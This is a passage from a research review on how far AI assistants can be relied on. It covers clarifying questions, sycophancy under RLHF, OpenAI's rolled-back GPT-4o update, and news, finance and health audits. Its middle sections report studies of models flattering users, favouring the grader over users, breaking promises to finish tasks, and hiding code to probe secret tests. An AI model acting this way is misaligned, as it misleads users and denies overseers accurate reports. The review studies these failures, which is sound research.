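The models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. On those 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On a set of software repairs, Gemini 3 Flash never asked any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and its success rate did not improve. GPT-5.2 asked in 81%, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, about the same as its 88% with full instructions. But it also asked too much, and an AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked any.

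Vague wording could be harder for a model to handle than a missing detail. A model told to use "the file" may pick one without asking, but it may ask if the instruction mentions no file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when a sentence in the prompt described the user as waiting to answer, but only 124 when it described a busy executive. Asking improved its progress on the tasks by 26 percentage points with the patient user and 17 with the executive.

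Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to spot. They modified 300 software and database tasks so that each had three to five pieces of information that were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Many of these gaps became apparent only during the work. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database may look complete until the model finds that nothing defines "quick". The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved within three tries, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing. "Gaps found" is the share of gaps that the model resolved by asking.

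| Model | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Gaps found | Software: full information | Software: had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

These scores are so low partly because a task counted as solved only if the model resolved every gap. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each gap will resolve all four in a task only 13% of the time, if the chances are independent. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking. Their results show how badly agents judge when they must ask, but not how often ordinary work requires them to.

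Trinh and colleagues score agents on both the share of gaps they find and the share of their questions that are relevant, so asking about everything scores poorly. An agent that finds four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. The GPT models asked too few questions. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on databases, but on software only 26% of its questions were relevant.

GPT-5.2 asked many questions in one experiment, while its successor GPT-5.4 asked few in the other. This may be partly because the experiments used different kinds of gaps as well as different models. Pu and colleagues removed details from the prompt, while Trinh and colleagues hid many of the gaps in the surrounding material. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the text of the database request and couldn't explore, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. A model may notice on first reading that a request is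 incomplete and still miss a problem that turns up halfway through the job.

Training can help models ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to do this, and it then solved more tasks. The gains carried over between software and databases. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model that solved 36.8% of a set of incomplete software tasks, about as many as GPT-5, while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Beyond a certain point, extra questions did not help or made results worse by adding irrelevant information.

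Telling models to ask clarifying questions seems to work less well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models instructed this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They propose rewarding a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as measured by a separate, fixed model. If a reply raises it from 20% to 80%, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the reply makes no difference, the reward is zero. A second reward depends on whether the query really was ambiguous, so that the model also learns when not to ask.

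### When the request contains a mistake

A request can also include something false. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that GPT-4 could be "overly gullible in accepting obviously false statements from a user". In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) measured this in medicine. They wrote 300 short patient cases, checked by doctors, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. They collected 5,400 outputs from six models and counted an output as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

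On average, the models did so in 66% of cases by default. Even GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate, did so in 53%. The researchers then added a warning to the prompt, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average fell to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Setting the models to always choose the most probable words made no significant difference, so random variation in wording wasn't the main cause.

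A doctor who types the name of a nonexistent disease presumably wants to treat the patient correctly, not to read an account of the disease. A model that elaborates on it may be taking the words literally, or it may be seeking approval by avoiding a contradiction that could displease the doctor. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. But adding one line to the prompt more than halved how often GPT-4o elaborated, which suggests that the model could often have questioned the invented detail and didn't do so by default.

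The test was much harsher than everyday use because every case contained an invented detail. The grading covered only those details, so the results don't show whether the warning also made models doubt real but rare diseases. That matters in a hospital, where most unfamiliar terms are real.

A larger follow-up used more natural material. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026), researchers sent more than a million prompts to nine models. Some contained real hospital discharge summaries with one invented recommendation, and others contained health myths from the discussion site Reddit. The models still repeated false claims, so the earlier result doesn't depend entirely on made-up diseases.

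### How training can reward agreement

RLHF can turn a slight human preference for agreement into a model's strong tendency to agree. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed human ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs.

Suppose raters have a slight bias and choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. In the usual statistical model, the reward model's scores for the two answers then differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In a standard simplified account, training towards high scores multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2*k*), where *k* is how strongly training optimizes for the reward. If *k* is 10, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that agreed with mistaken users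 40% of the time before this training would do so about 83% of the time afterwards.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect in general in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They show that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement if the model's responses that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than its other responses, and reduces it if they score lower. RLHF therefore needn't produce sycophancy, and would reduce it if raters knew the facts and marked down false agreement.

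OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

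OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so one training decision could affect the advice a very large number of people received.

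This is strong evidence that a company can train and release a sycophantic model without meaning to. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up button's role, because OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't report how much each contributed.

### Pressure from mistaken users

Sycophancy can also appear gradually in a long conversation. Researchers at the University of Arizona repeatedly made false statements to seven older models and argued with them. Three were OpenAI's (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), and the others were DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All the models were more easily swayed on obscure topics, as one would expect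 if models are better at resisting false claims about facts that appear often in their training data.

Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so the answer a person was left with could depend on when the conversation stopped. An error rate based on single questions would not reflect this inconsistency.

Two of the other results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 came out as the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it often replied sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably tell what its replies meant. Four models, including GPT-4o, corrected all their errors when they got a second chance, but a model that changed its answer every time someone questioned it would do the same. The result is reassuring only if these models also kept their correct answers under similar questioning.

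### Graders and users

Models can also seek approval from the automatic grader that scores their work in training. In one case, a user asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for an odd number, but a note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) chose this example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* because it was striking, but they also ran a systematic experiment.

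The difficulty is that graders usually reward what users want. A model that serves users and a model that serves the grader then behave identically. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred single ones. For another copy, the preferences were the other way round. The choice makes no difference to how the code works, so there is no independent reason to favour either. The measure is

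gap = *R*(grader prefers double, users single) − *R*(grader prefers single, users double),

where *R* is the rate at which the model uses double quotation marks. A positive gap means that it follows the grader more than the users. The researchers first tried the method on models that they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right one, though it worked less well for the model they had trained to please users.

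They then tested four stages of o3's reinforcement learning, from a run that aimed at capabilities and had no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later stages followed the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership. This makes it less likely that the later stages had simply absorbed the documents better.

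Another experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while others reversed these preferences.

| Stage of training | Broke promise: grader rewards finished tasks | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
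|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the other version when the documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when they stated the opposite. A company that tested it only while the grader rewarded honesty would get a very misleading impression of its honesty.

These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people used. The main tests all involved coding, and on some the trend was weak or uncertain. Still, Højmark and colleagues point to similar behaviour in released models. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement for GPT-4, hid code in its submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model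 it had tested with the same set-up.

### How strong the evidence is for each failure

The evidence is strongest for errors caused by wrong assumptions. Researchers removed known details from requests, checked the results against a known goal, and found that models succeeded more often when they could ask questions. Several experiments had similar results, on both short questions and long tasks and with models from three leading companies. But researchers created or selected the gaps, so the experiments don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong this way. They also don't measure how often users notice these errors, and premise 3 depends partly on that.

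The evidence for approval-seeking is the next strongest. It includes a documented failure in a product that hundreds of millions of people used and a controlled experiment that tracked the behaviour through training. The evidence for literalism towards honest users is weaker. The comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 relied on raters who had to guess what users meant, *DecodingTrust* dealt mostly with attempts to manipulate the model, and the medical results could reflect either literalism or a reluctance to disagree.

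Newer models have improved most at asking about details missing from the prompt. GPT-4 rarely recognised an ambiguous question even when told to look for one, while GPT-5.2 asked for the missing details in most software repair tasks with incomplete instructions and did about as well as it did with full instructions. Models from early 2026 were still poor at noticing gaps that emerged during the work, though newer models have since replaced them. GPT-4o also resisted repeated false statements better than GPT-3.5. There is no similar evidence that models have become less inclined to please graders, and in o3 that tendency grew during training.

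## Audits of the assistants people use

Unlike a benchmark such as AA-Omniscience, an audit tests the product that the public uses, including its web search, with everyday questions. Experts grade the replies, so the result depends heavily on what they count as a fault.

### Two studies of news

In December 2024, the BBC tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity (an assistant built around web search) with questions about 100 news stories. The BBC normally blocks AI companies from its website but lifted the block for the test. The prompts asked the assistants to use BBC articles where possible, and BBC journalists who knew the subjects graded the answers (Owen, 2025).

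According to BBC News' *AI chatbots unable to accurately summarise news, BBC finds*, 51% of AI chatbots' answers about the news had significant issues. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. ChatGPT and Copilot said Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon were still in office after they had left. Tom's Guide's *Damning new AI study shows that chatbots make errors summarizing the news* reports significant issues in over 60% of answers from Gemini, over 50% from Copilot and around 40% from ChatGPT and Perplexity.

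The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who graded the 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to local ones.

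Of the answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had some issue. The table shows the share of answers with each kind of significant issue. The columns for facts and context are calculated from the study's counts.

| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Facts | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
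| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

The facts column leaves out misquotations, which were a significant issue in 12% of the answers that contained a direct quote. With misquotations included, 20% of all answers had a significant accuracy problem, and the rate ranged from 18% to 22% across the four assistants.

The journalists judged half of the answers completely accurate and another 31% accurate apart from minor slips that wouldn't materially mislead anyone. About one answer in six contained a factual error serious enough to mislead, which is a poor record for questions like "Who is the Pope?" News reports often shortened the main finding to a claim that AI gets the news wrong 45% of the time, which these grades don't support.

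### What counts as a significant issue

Gemini had by far the most answers with significant issues but the fewest with serious factual errors. Its main fault was sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed a list of causes to CBC News and then gave five links, none to CBC.

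The test may have encouraged this, because every prompt began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini worded its answers to fit the request without finding the material. Few ordinary users would type such a request, so they would probably meet this problem less often than the 72% figure suggests. Still, anyone who wanted to check one of these answers would have had nothing to check it against.

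Some answers with no false statement in them were seriously misleading. ChatGPT, for example, stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. A reader would conclude that climate change had played a part in about 11% of them. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Wachter and colleagues would call the answer careless speech, but a grader who checked only the two numbers would have passed it.

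Other issues reflect the standards of public broadcasters more than the needs of readers. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT called some measures against climate change "positive", because readers might think NOS had made that value judgement. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside the study lists an over-confident tone and refusing to answer a legitimate news question as faults. It is reasonable to criticise a news service for these, but they are not factual errors.

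Many of the factual errors came from old information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. All the assistants struggled with the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had changed as the news developed.

### How much the questions and graders matter

The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The six questions with the highest rates averaged 44% and the six with the lowest averaged 15%, so an audit of the same products in the same fortnight could have reported either figure, depending on which questions it used. The organisers chose questions that audiences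 had asked and didn't select them for difficulty, which is a sensible compromise, but 30 questions are a small sample of what people ask about the news.

The share of answers with a significant issue also varied greatly between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster's set contained about 120 answers, so chance alone would typically move a result by up to nine percentage points either way. The rest of the variation could come from the assistants, which may have fewer good sources in some languages, or from stricter grading in some newsrooms. The EBU and BBC caution that they didn't design the study to separate these causes. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) tested the assistants in English and found significant issues in 53% of their answers (DW, *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals*, 2025).

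In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. That fall is too large to be due to chance, but the two tests weren't quite alike. The first used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which probably hides some of the improvement. The second also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which probably exaggerates it. The share of answers with serious accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could well be due to chance. ChatGPT's accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because it ran on GPT-4o both times.

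### The broadcasters' interest and the companies' replies

Public broadcasters are not neutral judges of AI assistants, because they compete with them for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. The EBU has joined a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out", and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 participants, is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

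Naming a dead pope as the current one is an error no matter who grades it, and readers can judge many of the errors from the published examples. The broadcasters' interest in the results matters more in borderline cases, where a journalist must decide whether a fault is significant. The strongest check would have been to have the same journalists grade some human-written answers mixed in with the assistants' answers. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much worse the assistants were than a newsroom. The EBU and BBC accept that all media organisations make errors of this type, but point out that newsrooms have established ways of correcting them.

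OpenAI responded to the first study by saying that it helps 300 million weekly users find quality content through summaries, quotes and clear links. It added that it had worked with partners to improve the accuracy of citations and would keep improving its search results. OpenAI didn't dispute the figures in the statements BBC News quoted. BBC News also asked the other three companies for comment. When the larger study appeared eight months later, DW quoted OpenAI's February statement.

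### News answers in 2026

When the EBU (2025) published the larger study, it was looking for ways to make the research ongoing. Other groups have since tested newer products with different methods.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, combined features of an audit and a benchmark. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they produced 150 five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages and tested six commercial AI systems on them with web search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the small, older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Comparable systems in earlier research scored about 70% to 80%.

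Gemini did worst in the broadcasters' audit but best in this test. Google had released a newer model between the two studies, but they also measured different things, since a multiple-choice test doesn't score links. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, which may have given it a slight advantage.

GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the BBC's restrictions on AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* explains that companies respecting those restrictions will cite the BBC less, however good their search is. All the questions came from BBC articles, so a company could lose marks for respecting the restrictions. The broadcasters avoided this problem in their own audit by lifting their blocks, but that gave the assistants better access to their articles than they normally have.

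All six systems did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi, but for Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources gave different details. Across all languages, more than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right source. Once a system had the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer.

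The systems did much worse on questions that contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in some questions, as someone who had misremembered a story might. Systems that had scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones, and the most easily misled system accepted the invented fact 64% of the time.

Chatbots did better in another 2026 test of false premises. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that NPR, an American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard built questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories. The two results probably differ because assistants can easily find articles that rebut well-known propaganda, whereas nobody has written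 a rebuttal of one person's faulty memory.

NPR and NewsGuard also compared chatbots with what people would otherwise use, which most audits don't do. They put their 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the falsehoods, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The test was small, but it counts against premise 1, at least for propaganda. NPR was also one of the 22 broadcasters in the EBU study, so testers with an interest in the outcome don't always produce results unfavourable to chatbots.

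Forum AI reported a much harsher figure in May 2026. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. But only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), so at least three-fifths of the failures involved only bias or sources. Grok had the highest rate of factual errors, at nearly 52%.

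### Elections and public services

Audits of civic information first raised a different complaint, that an assistant wouldn't answer. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, by Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024), tested three chatbots in the two weeks before the British general election of July 2024. The 100 questions came from fact-checkers and election guides. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, got 78% right and Perplexity 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini answered only ten of the questions, because Google had restricted what it could tell people about elections. Two of those answers were wrong, which is 2% of the questions asked or 20% of the questions answered.

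The researchers acknowledged that the grading was subjective. Asked for the leaders of the major parties, GPT-4o correctly named three but listed Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party, a post he had left in May. They marked the answer false but said "partially correct" would also have been defensible. Perplexity accepted the Labour Party's claim that 7.5 million people were on English hospital waiting lists. About 6.3 million people were actually on the main list, some of them waiting for more than one treatment. An earlier BBC article had presented the figure much as Perplexity did.

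Refusals had almost disappeared a year later. In the broadcasters' audit, the assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. NewsGuard saw this drop as one reason the chatbots repeated more false claims. Web search lets an assistant answer nearly any question, whether or not the pages it finds are reliable.

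The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested 11 models on questions about government services and found that they also rarely declined to answer when they lacked the information. Its test, CitizenQuery-UK, is a benchmark rather than an audit, with more than 22,000 questions and answers generated automatically from the government website gov.uk on subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration. The models' accuracy varied widely, with a long tail of bad answers that an average would hide. The institute believes that no advice is better than bad advice on these subjects, which is most convincing when people can look up the official page instead.

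The models were also wordy, and making them write less sometimes made them less accurate. When the researchers gave them examples to follow, the models wrote shorter answers that contained more information gov.uk didn't support, according to ODI. It is hard to tell whether the shorter length caused this, since the examples may also have led the models to use other material. Information that gov.uk doesn't support isn't necessarily false. Still, a developer who shortens answers to make them easier to read should check that they haven't become less reliable.

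### One rule, four nations

In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a series of assessments of how chatbots' answers change over time. For ten weeks, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff graded the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on matters of democratic importance.

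Asking the same questions every day can reveal faults that a single round would miss. If a chatbot gives an outdated answer for one week out of ten, an auditor who tests it on one random day has a 90% chance of missing the mistake. But even a large number of answers to 22 questions covers only 22 subjects.

Full Fact found many of the answers reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current, and several gave one nation's rule as if it applied across the UK, when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

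Prescription charges illustrate the problem. Adults in England pay a fixed charge for each item unless they are exempt, while prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Suppose a chatbot is asked whether people in the UK pay for prescriptions, and it answers that there is a fixed charge, with some exemptions. A grader whose answer key contains only the English rule would mark this right every time. A grader who requires the difference between nations would mark it wrong every time. If the answer were instead checked against the rule where each user lives, and users were spread across the UK in proportion to population, it would be right for the roughly 84% who live in England. The same answer could therefore score 100%, zero or 84%, depending on the grading method. It would also get full marks for consistency if the chatbot repeated it every day.

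The chatbot doesn't need to ask where the person lives, because one more sentence in its reply would cover everybody. That makes this kind of error easier to fix than many of those caused by underspecified requests. But someone in Cardiff who didn't know the rule would see nothing odd in the reply.

The consumer organisation Which? found a similar mistake about travel insurance. ChatGPT told a British tester that insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, a group of European countries without border checks between them. The rule applies only to people who need a visa, and UK residents don't. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* gives Perplexity the highest score, ChatGPT the second-lowest and Meta AI the lowest.

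### Money and health

Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports on a larger test in which Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers, put 121 financial questions to 18 models, five times each. The subjects included mortgages, pensions, student loans and inheritance tax. The 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time on average. They failed 46% of the time on the easiest questions and 88% on the hardest, which involved several tax rules at once.

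These figures depend on a strict standard, under which an answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Suppose a good answer needs ten such items and a model gets each one right 92% of the time. If the items are independent, the model passes 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, of the time, which happens to be the average pass rate in the study.

Omissions accounted for more than half of the failures. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated ones 2.3%, or about 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers, and the rest were of other kinds. If the incomplete answers contained nothing false, between about 5% and 25% of all answers were wrong, rather than the 57% the headline suggests. Omissions can still cost people money, since someone who gets a correct explanation of a tax allowance without the deadline for claiming it may lose the allowance.

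Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so people who can't afford an adviser are also likely to get worse answers from a chatbot. The gap between free models was even wider, with Claude Haiku 4.5 failing 82% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 56%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, is paid and failed 39% of the time.

Saturn sells to financial advisers, who stand to gain if the public distrusts chatbots, so its choice of required items deserves scrutiny. It would also help to know how often human advisers meet the same standard. The results soon became dated, because shortly after Randall's article appeared on 21 September, ChatGPT's free plan moved to GPT-6 Luna, which Saturn hadn't tested.

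*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". That label is a judgement of quality that could cover dangerous omissions or poor advice as well as false statements. The figure also combines all five products, so it doesn't show how any one of them performed.

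Unsupported statements are a separate problem. Suzgun and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues in which 30% to 50% of the individual statements in medical answers may have lacked adequate support from the sources cited. Such a statement can still be true, but a patient can't confirm it by following the link beside it.

### Why audits and benchmarks disagree

A benchmark question usually asks for one fact, while auditors grade a whole reply. If a reply contains 20 factual statements and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, 18% of replies will contain at least one error. That is close to the 17% of answers in which the broadcasters' journalists found a serious factual problem. The real errors weren't independent, and many replies were shorter, but a model can be right about nearly every fact and still give a flawed answer to one question in six.

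Answer options also help a model. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, the systems still correctly answered 51% to 61% of the questions about that day's news, compared with 20% for random guessing. They could evidently work out many answers from the options and what they already knew. With search on but no options to choose from, even the best systems scored 11% to 13% lower. Guessing explains little of that drop, because a system that knew 94% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 95%.

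AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, so it understates the reliability of products that search for answers. But search also introduces errors that a recall test can't detect. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini answered with jokes from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes and presented them as reporting.

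Finally, benchmarks and audits often test different generations of product. Companies publish benchmark scores for their best models on release day, usually at the highest effort settings. An audit with human graders takes months. The broadcasters collected their answers in May and June 2025 and published the results in October. By then, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default in ChatGPT's free version.

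## Studies of how people judge and use the answers

A false answer does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. The journalists in the broadcasters' audit found serious factual errors in about one in six answers, but they knew the subjects and were looking for mistakes. Most users are less able to spot errors, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. Researchers can test premise 2, that readers cannot tell which statements are false, by showing people right and wrong answers and asking how much they trust each one.

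### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer to every question. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a model the paper calls GPT-4o, although its method section names the smaller GPT-4o mini. Nobody saw the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

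In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and rated the answers. The researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right answer had the higher rating. Random guessing would score 50% and perfect judgment 100%. Participants scored about 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' likely mistakes that participants didn't get from the explanations.

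In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer of their own after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. The averages that Steyvers and colleagues report imply roughly the following for every 1,000 questions:

| | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed | 425 | 395 |
| Participant chose another answer | 70 | 110 |

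Participants accepted about 86% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones. By overruling the model, they lost 70 right answers and gained about 59, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. This is close to what premise 2 predicts.

But these people probably gained from using the model. They got about 48% of the questions right, whereas crowd workers without specialised knowledge got about 35% on similar questions in earlier research. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, someone who can't spot a model's errors may be better off using it, provided it is right more often than they would be on their own.

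Participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, particularly on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, well below its score on MMLU as a whole, so anyone used to a chatbot that handles easy questions well would have guessed too high. This overestimation doesn't affect the 60% figure, which depends on the order of a person's ratings and not on their general level.

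In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. Participants trusted an answer much less if it began "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text didn't help them judge which answers were right. They ranked the right answer higher in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference small enough to be chance.

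The caveats in this experiment were unrelated to the model's confidence, since each question appeared with every style. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong. Their own answers did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the correct one, though outside the laboratory a doubtful reader can look it up.

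### Friendly and conversational answers

An answer's tone affects trust, as its length does. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, 477 people believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The researchers say this is because a conversational manner weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition.

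Everyone received a false answer, so the experiment can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling true from false. The style may raise their trust in true answers just as much. The researchers also supplied the questions, and a person who really had cancer might check more carefully or be more eager to believe the claim about ginger.

Nearly half of the participants who could check the information did so. Trust fell only among those who clicked to check, and a small warning icon alone did not lower it. People who choose to click may be more sceptical to begin with, which may explain some of the difference. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also found that checking depends on the user. Some of their participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, and participants continued to rely on the chatbot even though fact-checking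 tools were available. A warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers.

An average rate of checking can therefore be misleading. If half of a chatbot's users check every answer and half check nothing, the average user appears to catch half the errors, but the users who check nothing catch none of the errors they receive.

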